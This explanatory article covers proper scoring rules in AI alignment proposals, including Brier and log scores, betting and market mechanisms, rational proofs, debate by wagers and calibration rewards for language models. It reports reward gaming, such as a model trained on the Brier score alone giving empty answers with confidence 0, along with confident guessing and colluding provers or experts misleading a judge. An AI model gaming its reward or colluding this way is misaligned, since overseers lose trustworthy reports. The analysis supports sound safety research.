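# Proper scoring rules in AI alignment proposals: where they secure honest reports and where they can be gamed

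## What a proper scoring rule is and what its honesty guarantee assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to an agent's stated probability once the outcome is known. If the rule is strictly proper, an agent that wants the highest expected score can get it only by stating the probability it actually believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea from meteorology, where it was used to grade weather forecasts, to economics, psychology and machine learning. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have since used it in several proposals for getting honest answers from AI models.

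An overseer (a developer, a user or a supervising program) may want to know what a model believes, for instance whether the code it has just written contains a security hole, but can only observe and reward what the model says. If a confident answer is rewarded more than a hesitant one, the overseer can learn very little from the model's confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that interpretability techniques, which read a model's internal computations, can sometimes determine what it assesses to be true. When researchers lack this insight, "honesty" has no working definition. A scoring rule doesn't require looking inside the model, because it uses only the report and the outcome. It does assume that the model has a belief to report, meaning here a probability that the model holds and that guides what it says.

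### Scores for stated probabilities

Consider a question with a yes-or-no answer. The agent's belief is a probability p that the answer is yes, its report is a probability r, and the outcome x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives the order of events: the overseer announces the scoring rule S, the agent reports, the outcome occurs, and the agent receives S(r, x). Before the outcome occurs, the agent expects to earn

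p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if the report r = p maximizes this sum, whatever p is. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, illustrate the difference with the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happens and 0 otherwise. An agent with a belief of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 whether it reports 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. The honest report maximizes its expected score, but so do exaggerated ones, so the zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper.

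Two strictly proper rules recur throughout the alignment literature. The Brier score is minus the squared gap between report and outcome:

S(r, x) = −(x − r)².

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, so it is ln r after a yes and ln(1 − r) after a no. Unlike the Brier score, which never falls below −1, the log score has no lower limit, and an agent that gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

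Brier (1950) proposed the first of these rules in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. He described forecasters who found it easier to study the grading scheme than the weather, and who hedged or "played the system" as a result. He wanted a scheme that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. I. J. Good proposed the log score two years later, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" and counted low scores as good, so his scores are twice the size of those used here and have the opposite sign.

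Suppose an agent believes a claim with probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it has a 0.7 chance of scoring −0.3² = −0.09 and a 0.3 chance of scoring −0.7² = −0.49, which averages to −0.21. The table gives the same calculation for two other reports, for the log score, and for a third rule in which the score is the probability the agent gave to what happened.

| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected linear payment |
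|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

The honest report has the highest expected score under both the Brier and log rules. For the Brier score, calculus shows that this holds for any probability p, not just 0.7. The expected score of reporting r is −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², and its slope in r is 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which is zero only at r = p.

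The last column shows the linear rule, the standard example of a rule that fails to reward honest reports. It pays the agent in proportion to the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, an idea Gneiting and Raftery note is intuitively appealing. If the agent believes 0.7 and reports r, its expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1, so it reports certainty. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, shows that under the linear rule an agent reports 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. The overseer therefore learns only whether the agent's belief is above or below one half.

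### The convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a theorem associated with the statistician Leonard Savage describes all of them at once. Let G(p) be the expected score of an agent that believes p and says so. Gneiting and Raftery prove, under mild technical conditions, that a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere, like a hanging chain) and the scores have the form

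S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r) · (x − r),

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and substituting this into the formula gives back −(x − r)².

The formula describes a straight line that touches the curve at the report r. Putting p in place of x gives the line's height at p, which is the score an agent with belief p expects from reporting r. A line that touches a strictly convex curve lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so the agent expects the full height G(p) only if it reports p. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives essentially this proof, along with its converse. The converse uses the fact that, for any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the belief. Under a proper rule, an honest agent always receives the highest of these lines at its belief, and the upper edge of a family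 of straight lines is convex.

Healy derives the same curve from bets. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if an event happens, $100 if it does not, and $75 for certain. A person who cares only about the expected amount takes the first bet if they think the event's probability is above 0.75, the second if they think it is below 0.25, and the sure money in between, so the choice places their belief in one of three ranges. Adding more bets to the menu makes the ranges narrower, and in the limit every belief has its own bet. A scoring rule is such a menu, and the report is the choice from it. Actual bets and markets can therefore do the same job as a formula. The method can fail when people are risk-averse. Someone with a belief of 0.8 may well take the sure $75 over a bet worth $80 on average, which puts their belief in the wrong range. One remedy that Healy describes is to reward the agent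 with chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money, so that how the agent values larger and smaller sums no longer matters.

The curve has two consequences that matter a good deal for AI systems. One concerns the cost of a lie. An agent that believes p and reports r loses the vertical distance between the curve and the line it chose, a quantity that mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. Under the Brier score the loss is (p − r)². Under the log score it is

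p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, use this to prove in one line that the log score is strictly proper, since the divergence is never negative and is zero only when report and belief agree.

A strict incentive can still be very weak. Reporting 0.71 for a belief of 0.70 worsens the expected score by 0.0001 under the Brier score and about 0.00024 under the log score. Any other motive, or a little noise in training, can easily outweigh that difference. The overseer can enlarge the penalty by multiplying all scores by a constant, which leaves the optimal report unchanged, but choosing a cleverer formula does not help much. Healy shows that if payments must stay between 0 and 1, the total curvature available is limited and the Brier score spreads it evenly,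 so every other rule within those bounds is weaker than the Brier score somewhere. The choice of formula does change where the incentive is strong. An agent that believes 0.999 and reports 0.99 loses about 0.00008 under the Brier score and about 0.0067 under the log score, some eighty times as much. For rare disasters, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand may be all that matters, this is a serious reason to prefer the log score, though its unbounded losses cause other problems.

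The second consequence is that an honest agent can expect a higher score on some questions than on others. Its expected Brier score is −0.25 at a belief of 0.5, −0.21 at 0.7 and about −0.01 at 0.99. No report about a fair coin can raise the expected score above −0.25, while an honest report about a near-certain event gets almost the maximum. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery insist that scores are comparable only between forecasters who faced exactly the same situations, since weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others. The difference in expected scores also gives an agent a motive to make the world more predictable, if it has any way to do so.

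Meteorologists tried to correct for the difficulty of the question with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these scores are generally improper even when the original rule is proper. The gain from hedging shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows, at least for the version based on the Brier score. Still, dividing by something that the outcomes help to determine may make a proper rule improper, while Waghmare and Ziegel note that adding an amount that depends only on the outcome is harmless.

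### Honest, calibrated and well informed

A score reflects several things, and the honesty guarantee covers only one of them, so a good score does not by itself show that a model is honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie under pressure, defines honesty as agreement between what a model states and what it believes, and accuracy as agreement between what it believes and the truth. To measure honesty, the test has to establish the model's beliefs separately, which it does by asking factual questions without any pressure to deceive and checking that the model's answers to related questions are consistent.

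When an agent is unsure, what counts as an honest report depends on how it interprets the question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which studies whether training can bring out what a model knows but does not say, notes that an agent asked about some quantity could take the question as asking for a value it believes to be correct, its probability that the quantity takes a given value, or, where the values are numbers, the average it expects. A scoring rule for probabilities uses the second interpretation, so an honest agent here is one whose report equals its belief, r = p.

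Calibration is a different property, and it applies to a series of reports. An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% are true. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best to say 0.3 every time. This forecaster is honest and perfectly calibrated, but almost useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The resulting average score is −0.21, which is worse than the score of about −0.095 for the forecasts Brier lists. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness means that the probabilities are concentrated on few outcomes.

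A forecaster can be calibrated without being honest. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster who knows exactly which days still says 0.3 every time. That forecaster would pass any calibration test, so good calibration is weak evidence of candour for an overseer worried that a model withholds what it knows. A strictly proper score does penalise the withholding. Under the Brier score, this forecaster averages −0.21, while reporting the truth would have scored 0. An honest agent can also be miscalibrated. If it sincerely gives 0.9 to claims of which only 70% are true, it expects an average Brier score of −0.09 but receives −0.25.

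*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast that the available documents support and the best forecast given what the model has gathered from them. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the number the model states. Strict propriety makes a reporting gap of zero the unique optimum given what the model has read, but it does not provide the information in documents the model never opened.

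A proper scoring rule does reward an agent for reading more before it reports, though. Wang and Yu show that further information never lowers an honest agent's expected score, because that score is a convex function of the agent's belief. For example, an agent with a belief of 0.7 might read a report that is equally likely to move its belief to 0.9 or 0.5. Its expected Brier score before reading is −0.21. After reading, its expected score is −0.09 at a belief of 0.9 and −0.25 at 0.5, which average to −0.17. The honesty guarantee doesn't cover whether that gain of 0.04 justifies the effort of reading.

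### From payments to training

When training language models, alignment researchers replace the payment with a reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces an output in response to a prompt, and a program or another model assigns that output a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) states the objective as maximizing the expected reward over the training prompts and the outputs the model samples in response. Where a program can check the answer, developers commonly use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives the model an incentive to guess, because a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.1, while an admission of ignorance receives 0.

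That reward has the same problem as the linear rule. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses between given options, works through the case in which the model samples its answer from its own probabilities. Its expected reward is then the probability it placed on the right option, so an unsure model earns most by putting all its probability on the option it thinks most likely. Subtracting the probability of the sampled option from the reward fixes this, because the average update then points in the direction that improves the Brier score. Three training runs compared the corrected reward with ordinary training on labelled examples, at about the same accuracy. The calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) fell from 0.099 to 0.093 in the first run, from 0.100 to 0.071 in the second and from 0.079 to 0.064 in the third. Three runs are few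 and the first difference is small, but the error fell each time.

Machine learning used scoring rules well before this. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that a scoring rule with its sign reversed is a loss function, the quantity that a learning algorithm is designed to minimize. When developers first train a language model to predict the next word, the loss they use is the log score with its sign reversed. Applying the rule to a probability that the model writes out as part of its answer is newer.

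The guarantee means something slightly different when a scoring rule is used for training instead of payment. In the original theory, an agent already has a belief, uses it to work out its expected score, and chooses a report. Wu defends applying this picture to AI systems by arguing that optimisation produces them, so they behave rationally with respect to their training loss. But a training algorithm works with actual outcomes. Over many questions, it pushes the stated probabilities towards the frequencies with which things turn out true, as far as the model can tell the questions apart. If the model began with a sincere but inflated 0.9 on claims that hold 70% of the time, training pushes the report towards 0.7, but the mathematics does not determine whether the belief changes too or the model only learns what number to write. The honest report and the report that training favours are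 the same when the belief is well calibrated and the report draws on everything the model knows. Much of the difficulty in alignment comes from cases where these conditions cannot be assumed.

Even within training, a model's incentive depends on more than the reward, because the algorithm may transform the reward before using it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains a model with the score of its forecast as the entire reward. To preserve the scoring rule's incentive, it adjusts that reward only by subtracting the average reward of the forecasts sampled for the same question.

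The guarantee of honesty thus rests on five assumptions, each of which enters the argument at a definite point.

1. Fixed question: the agent cannot choose which questions count towards its score, since it could otherwise gain by favouring predictable ones over uncertain ones.
2. Faithful training: the training method pushes the agent towards the highest expected score, and not towards some altered version of it.
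3. No influence: the report does not change the outcome, so that p stays the same number whichever r the agent considers.
4. True outcome: the overseer observes the outcome that enters the score, and this outcome is the very fact that the question asked about.
5. Own score only: the agent maximises its own expected score and wants nothing else, whether for itself or for another agent.

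## Paying for probabilities with bets, markets and spot checks

In some alignment proposals, agents bet with each other, trade in a market, or answer a question that someone then spot-checks, all without a scoring formula. Whether honesty is the agents' best strategy depends on the terms of the arrangement. Much of the same mathematics applies because a scoring rule is itself a menu of bets, but these arrangements don't all secure honesty in the same way.

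### Bets at a random price

An overseer can learn about an agent's belief by offering to sell it a ticket that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and nothing if it is no. An agent with belief p expects to gain by buying at any price below p and to lose at any price above it, so a single offer reveals only whether p is above or below the price. To learn p itself, the overseer can ask for a report r, draw a price q at random between 0 and 1, and sell the agent the ticket at price q if q is below r. *Better prediction of probabilities through auctions* (2015), a blog post, likens this kind of deal to a Vickrey auction, in which the winner's own bid does not set the price. The report determines whether the agent buys but not what it pays. Overstating p therefore commits the agent to buying at some prices where it expects to lose, and understating p makes it miss some prices where it expects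 to gain.

If every price is equally likely, the agent's expected profit is

∫₀ʳ (p − q) dq = pr − r²/2,

which is highest at r = p. The overseer can also skip the draw and pay the average over all prices, which is r − r²/2 after a yes and −r²/2 after a no. That is half the Brier score plus a bonus of one half after a yes, and the bonus is harmless as long as the agent's report cannot change the outcome.

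Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave the general result, which is that practically every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is an average of such bets. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains it with a decision about an umbrella. Suppose carrying one costs 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, while going without costs 4 in rain and nothing otherwise. It then makes sense to carry the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 2/5. Beliefs of 0.41 and 0.99 lead to the same action and the same loss, so a rule based on this one decision is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face has to average over many such cutoffs. If w(q) is the weight on cutoff q (how likely it is to come up, multiplied by what is at stake when it does), the scores are

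S(r, 1) = −∫ᵣ¹ (1 − q) w(q) dq and S(r, 0) = −∫₀ʳ q w(q) dq.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the log score. The rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere. If the weight is zero between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, an agent with a belief in that range can report any number in the range without lowering its expected score. Pruss (2026) has since given a simpler representation of this kind that doesn't assume continuity.

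Small lies lose the agent little because a false report changes whether it buys only at prices between its belief and its report. If an agent believes 0.7, reports 0.8 and faces a uniformly random price, it makes a bad purchase one time in ten and overpays by 0.05 on average when it does, for an expected loss of 0.005. Halving the lie halves both the number of bad purchases and the average overpayment, so the loss falls to a quarter. The log score penalizes lies about near-certain events more heavily than the Brier score does because it puts more weight on extreme prices. At a price of 0.995, its weight is about 201, compared with 2 for the Brier score.

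The overseer can choose the weights to suit the decisions that depend on the report. Levinstein points out that the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 chance of a house burning down matters for buying insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly does, so even the log score is an imperfect fit. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that estimate their chance of completing a long task. One of its rules uses weights proportional to q(1 − q)³, which are concentrated at low prices, so it penalizes most heavily an agent that is confident of success in a run that then fails. Such overconfidence can delay the agent in handing the task to a human.

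A single price is sometimes better. Wang and Yu consider an overseer who wants the agent to gather information and knows how informative the search could be. If payments must stay within fixed limits, a single bet priced at the agent's starting belief gives the strongest incentive to search. The overseer then learns whether the evidence raised or lowered that belief, but not by how much.

### Bets in which an opponent picks the side

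The statistician Bruno de Finetti based his account of probability on a different bet. The agent names a price r for the ticket, and an opponent decides whether the agent must buy or sell at that price, and how many tickets. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane write the agent's payoff as c(x − r), where x is the amount the ticket pays and c is the number of tickets, chosen by the opponent. A negative c means the agent sells.

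This payment is linear in r, as is the payment under the linear rule, where an agent with a belief of 0.7 reports certainty. The agent gains by exaggerating under the linear rule because nobody can take the other side. The bet would also fail if its direction were fixed, because an agent that always had to buy one ticket would expect to gain p − r and would name a price of zero. But the opponent chooses the direction after seeing the price, and so can use any error against the agent. With a limit of one ticket, an opponent who knows the agent's belief can inflict an expected loss of |p − r|, which is zero only at the honest price. Reporting 0.71 for a belief of 0.70 then leads to an expected loss of 0.01, a hundred times the penalty under the Brier score.

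The honest price is the only one that no opponent can exploit, but it is not always the most profitable. Suppose the agent gives the event a probability of 0.7 and knows that its opponent gives it 0.5. At any price above 0.5, the opponent considers the ticket overpriced and sells. The agent can name 0.51, buy a ticket it values at 0.7, and expect a profit of 0.19, while the honest price of 0.7 would earn it nothing in expectation. De Finetti worried that the announced price might reflect the agent's guess about the opponent's opinion, as Schervish and colleagues recount. He turned to the Brier score because it involves no opponent. The problem matters for alignment because in one version of AI debate the opponent is a second model.

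An opponent can exploit some errors without knowing anything about the subject. If the agent prices both "rain" and "no rain" at 0.6, the opponent sells it one ticket of each for 1.2 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out 1, so the agent loses 0.2 whether or not it rains. The Brier score penalises the same inconsistency: the two reports score −0.52 together in either case, while 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored −0.50. Schervish and colleagues prove that, for strictly proper rules in general and under mild conditions, a set of probabilities is open to a sure loss exactly when some alternative (which may have to be a randomised forecast) scores better in every possible case.

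### Markets in which each trader pays off the last

A bet needs someone to take the other side, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. Scoring experts one by one avoids that problem but leaves the overseer with several different numbers to combine. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed the market scoring rule to deal with both. The market displays a current probability, and anyone may replace it with a new one. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) gives the payment to a trader who changes the probability from r₀ to r₁ as

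S(r₁, x) − S(r₀, x),

so each trader receives the change in score that the trade caused. By the time the trader arrives, r₀ is fixed, and subtracting its score does not alter which report is best.

Suppose the market uses the Brier score and a trader moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If the answer is yes, the score improves from −0.25 to −0.09 and the trader earns 0.16. If the answer is no, the score falls from −0.25 to −0.49 and the trader pays 0.24. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04, the square of the distance moved. If the same trader moved it to 0.9 instead, the expected gain would be zero. Someone who agrees with the current probability expects to lose money by moving it, so they leave it alone.

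| Trade | Payment if yes | Payment if no |
|---|---|---|
| First trader moves 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Second trader moves 0.7 to 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total paid by the sponsor | 0.09 | −0.11 |

The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the difference in score between the final probability and the first one. If the first probability is 0.5, this is at most 0.25 under the Brier score, however many people trade. For the log score, Wang and Yu give a limit of ln 2 (about 0.69) on a yes-or-no question, multiplied by the factor the sponsor uses to scale the payments. Traders can lose money, so Hanson's design needs a way to ensure that they can cover their bets. The wagering mechanisms that Wang and Yu describe need no sponsor. Participants put up stakes, and each gains or loses according to how their score compares with the average of the others. With equal stakes, these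 payments sum to zero.

Honesty is optimal here for a myopic trader, who considers only the payment for the current trade. A trader who expects to return may do better by bluffing first and correcting the price later. Frongillo and Waggoner report that prediction markets have made limited use of automated market makers, the family of programs that includes Hanson's rule, though blockchain exchanges have used them to trade billions of dollars of assets.

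### Spot checks on answers too large to verify

Everything so far has assumed that the answer eventually becomes known. The answer to a hard computation is already determined, but working it out may take more computation than the overseer can do. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) shows that the overseer can still use a scoring rule to pay for the right answer. One such computation is counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, meaning the choices of values for its variables that make it true. A formula with n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. Testing one is easy, but no known method is practical for counting all the satisfying ones when n is large.

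The protocol has a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with an ordinary computer:

1. The prover states a count y.
2. The verifier picks one assignment at random and tests it, recording b = 1 if it satisfies the formula and b = 0 if not.
3. The verifier treats r = y/2ⁿ as a forecast that b would be 1, and pays 2 − 2(b − r)², which is the Brier score doubled and shifted so that it is never negative.

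The prover knows the count, so the only uncertainty comes from the verifier's random choice of assignment. The true probability of b = 1 is the true count divided by 2ⁿ, so reporting the correct count earns the most in expectation. For a formula with three variables and five satisfying assignments out of eight, reporting five earns 1.53125 in expectation and reporting four earns 1.5. The verifier never checks the count. The arrangement also guarantees two of the five assumptions by design: the prover's report cannot influence the outcome, because the verifier draws the assignment independently of it, and the verifier observes the outcome directly.

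The weakness is that the penalty for a small error can be tiny. With n variables, misstating the count by k lowers the expected reward by 2(k/2ⁿ)². For an error of one, that is 0.03125 with three variables, about 2 × 10⁻¹² with twenty, and about 10⁻⁶⁰ with a hundred. A prover could skip the count, test a million random assignments and report the share that satisfied the formula, losing at most 0.0000005 of its reward on average. Its estimate would be fine for many purposes but useless for deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula when the true share is close to half. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, warn that a prover facing so small a loss may "get lazy" and return a default answer. Azar and Micali remark that the prover could be any process that maximises the reward, not just a person seeking money. If a noisy training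 algorithm produced that process, a difference of 10⁻⁶⁰ would be effectively zero.

Asking several questions makes matters worse, because the prover might lie on the first to earn a larger reward later. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking each successive reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the smallest possible lie reduces the expected reward by Δ, they multiply the reward by Δ/(1 + Δ) at each step, so that all future rewards together are less than the prover would lose by lying now. With twenty variables, Δ is about 10⁻¹², and the second answer earns roughly a trillionth as much as the first. Honesty is still provably the best strategy, but the prover has almost no incentive to answer the later questions truthfully.

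Chen and colleagues get a much larger penalty by using more than one prover. The provers share the total payment and may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questions start. The verifier cross-checks their answers, and two provers and three rounds of messages are enough to make a wrong answer reduce the total payment by a fixed amount, however large the problem. This holds for a very wide class of yes-or-no questions, including whether more than half of the assignments satisfy a formula. The result still assumes unlimited computing power, and keeping two copies of an AI model from coordinating may be harder than keeping two abstract provers apart.

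Spot checks must also be unpredictable. If the prover in the counting protocol knew in advance that the chosen assignment would satisfy the formula, it would claim that every assignment does. Campanelli and Datta's *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational* examines a subtler version of this problem. Cryptographers often replace a verifier's random challenges with the output of a public hash function, a fixed scrambling procedure, so that the prover can work alone. When Campanelli and Datta applied this to two established rational proofs, both lost their guarantee. Even under a strengthened version, a cheating prover could search for a false claim that earned almost as much as an honest one.

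### Betting on what a judge will conclude

For many questions that people would like to ask AI systems, no outcome arrives in time to check the answer, and no random part of it can be tested quickly. Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (written in 2014, reposted in 2020) proposes settling such questions with bets on a person's future opinion. Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty, and both want to convince Judy, the judge. Judy could decide if she heard all the arguments, but she has little time. So she asks each of them to bet that she would side with them after hearing the case. If either declines, she treats the matter as settled without hearing the arguments.

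If Alice and Bob are willing to bet at nearly the same odds, Judy can take those odds as the probability that she would be convinced. If their odds are far apart, she can profit from the disagreement. Suppose each is willing to stake $200 to win $100. Judy accepts both bets, hears the arguments, collects $200 from the loser and pays $100 to the winner. She keeps $100 whichever way she decides, so the money gives her no reason to favour either side. At low stakes the odds would be weak evidence, since people will pay a small premium just to influence her. Judy therefore raises the stakes until the odds meet or her profit from the gap pays for her time.

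Christiano then applies the method to the parts of an argument. Either side may make a claim, such as a summary of what a study found, and the other may offer a competing version. They bet on which one Judy would find more helpful, and she investigates only if their odds differ enough to justify her time. She has to interpret each claim as she would have understood it at the start, so Bob cannot win with "the ellipsoid algorithm is efficient" by explaining later that "efficient" has a technical meaning. In Christiano's main example, two experts, one of whom wants to mislead, argue about the number of trees in North America. They split the total by country, then into east and west of the Mississippi, and so on, until they disagree about a particular hill, where Judy can easily tell who is right. A liar who foresees this should be unwilling to bet much on the original figure.

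In a long argument, each side bets minutes of Judy's attention instead of dollars. Each starts with a budget, and a side that runs out can make no further claims. To keep luck from deciding the result, Christiano suggests that with N comparable claims, the stake on each should be at most 1/√N of the total pool. With an hour of attention and 100 claims, that allows six minutes per claim. The stakes add up to 600 minutes, so one hour of Judy's time can support bets worth ten hours of checking, and nested arguments can widen the gap exponentially. Christiano had in mind people delegating decisions to very intelligent machines, where the overseer's time is scarce and the machines' time is plentiful.

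The bets are on what Judy will believe, not on what is true. An expert who knows the right answer, but also knows that a bad argument will mislead Judy, should bet on the wrong answer. The scheme is therefore at most as reliable as Judy's judgement after a full hearing, and less reliable if the odds fail to predict that judgement.

Two commenters doubted that the odds would do so. One, cousin_it, objected that the odds would depend on which side was richer and so more tolerant of risk. Christiano answered that it is enough for one side to accept a risk equal to the value of Judy's time, and that otherwise she can hand out budgets of minutes. The other, lionhearted, pointed out that an opponent's willingness to bet is itself evidence. Someone who is 99% sure should in theory risk 80 units to win 1, for an expected gain of 0.19 units. If the opponent's willingness lowers their confidence to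 98%, the same bet has an expected loss of 0.62 units. Christiano did not reply to this objection, which is a real difficulty for the scheme because Judy would take a cautious expert's refusal to bet as a concession.

The objection most relevant to AI also came from cousin_it. On questions with more than two possible answers, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, who cannot check a malicious expert's work when no other expert contradicts it. Christiano agreed that the scheme works only if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that this is less likely to happen by chance when there are more possible answers than experts. He was counting on some experts wanting to argue for the truth "because it is the truth", a motive the bets do not provide.

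## Rewarding a model for its answer and its confidence together

Many questions need no judge, because a program can compare a model's answer with a known one. Developers can then score the model's stated confidence against the result. But a language model that writes an answer and then states its confidence has chosen the claim it is scored on, unlike a weather forecaster, who does not choose tomorrow's weather. This breaks the fixed-question assumption. An honest agent expects its best Brier score when it is certain whether a claim is true, and a model can always produce an answer that is certain to be wrong. Below, p is the chance that the model's answer is right, as far as the model can tell, and r is the confidence it states.

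### Charging for wrong answers

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with this reward and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. It answered 12.4% of them correctly and reported almost complete confidence throughout. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, it named the wrong person with 100% confidence.

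Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang proposed a remedy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026. The examiner announces a confidence threshold t, pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and charges t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, restate the scheme and prove that it works as intended. The expected payment for answering is

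p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer costs 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right therefore expects to gain 0.2 by answering at the lowest of these thresholds and to lose 0.6 by answering at 0.75.

With one threshold, as with a single bet, we learn only whether p is above or below it. Damani and colleagues trained a model with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the same scheme at t = 0.5 on a different scale. They then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, its calibration error was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 of the model trained only for right answers. They also warn that a model that has learned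 to decline hard questions may stop getting better at them.

Averaging over many thresholds recovers p itself, much as averaging over prices did for bets. Suppose a model that states confidence r answers in every exam with a threshold below r and abstains in the rest. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the model receives

f(r) = ∫₀ʳ w(t) dt for a right answer, and g(r) = −∫₀ʳ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

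With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these rewards are 2r − r² and −r². Damani and colleagues use the same rewards but derived them from the Brier score.

### Correctness plus the Brier score

Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let x be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = x − (x − r)².

A right answer scores 0.99 when the model reports a confidence of 0.9 and 0.51 when it reports 0.3. A wrong answer scores -0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and -0.09 at 0.3.

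The reward starts with x because a model trained on the Brier score alone can get the maximum score every time by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. The model was soon giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy had fallen to zero.

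Adding x does not disturb the incentive for honesty, since x does not depend on r. The expected reward is

p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r² = p² − (p − r)².

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of r = p, which yields an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove both results in a single theorem.

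Their general proof covers other scoring rules and shows how much a right answer must pay. Call this payment λ, and let G(p) again be the expected score of an honest report. An honest model then expects λp + G(p), and the slope of this sum is

λ + S(p, 1) − S(p, 0).

The model never gains from a worse answer if this slope is never negative, which requires S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) ≤ λ for every p. Under the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. Under the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. The reward for correctness has to outweigh the fall in G as p rises from zero, which is vertical at first under the log score. G falls there because it is harder to predict whether an answer is right when it has a small chance of being right than when it has none.

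Making the reward for correctness only just large enough has a drawback, because the expected RLCR reward, p², is almost flat near zero. If a model improves its chance on a hard question from 0.05 to 0.10, its expected reward rises by 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under the right-or-wrong reward. An improvement from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 0.0875. RLCR therefore gives a model little incentive to start improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Halving the weight on the Brier score would raise the gain from 0.0075 to about 0.029, but would also halve the penalty for misstating confidence.

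### What the combined reward did in training

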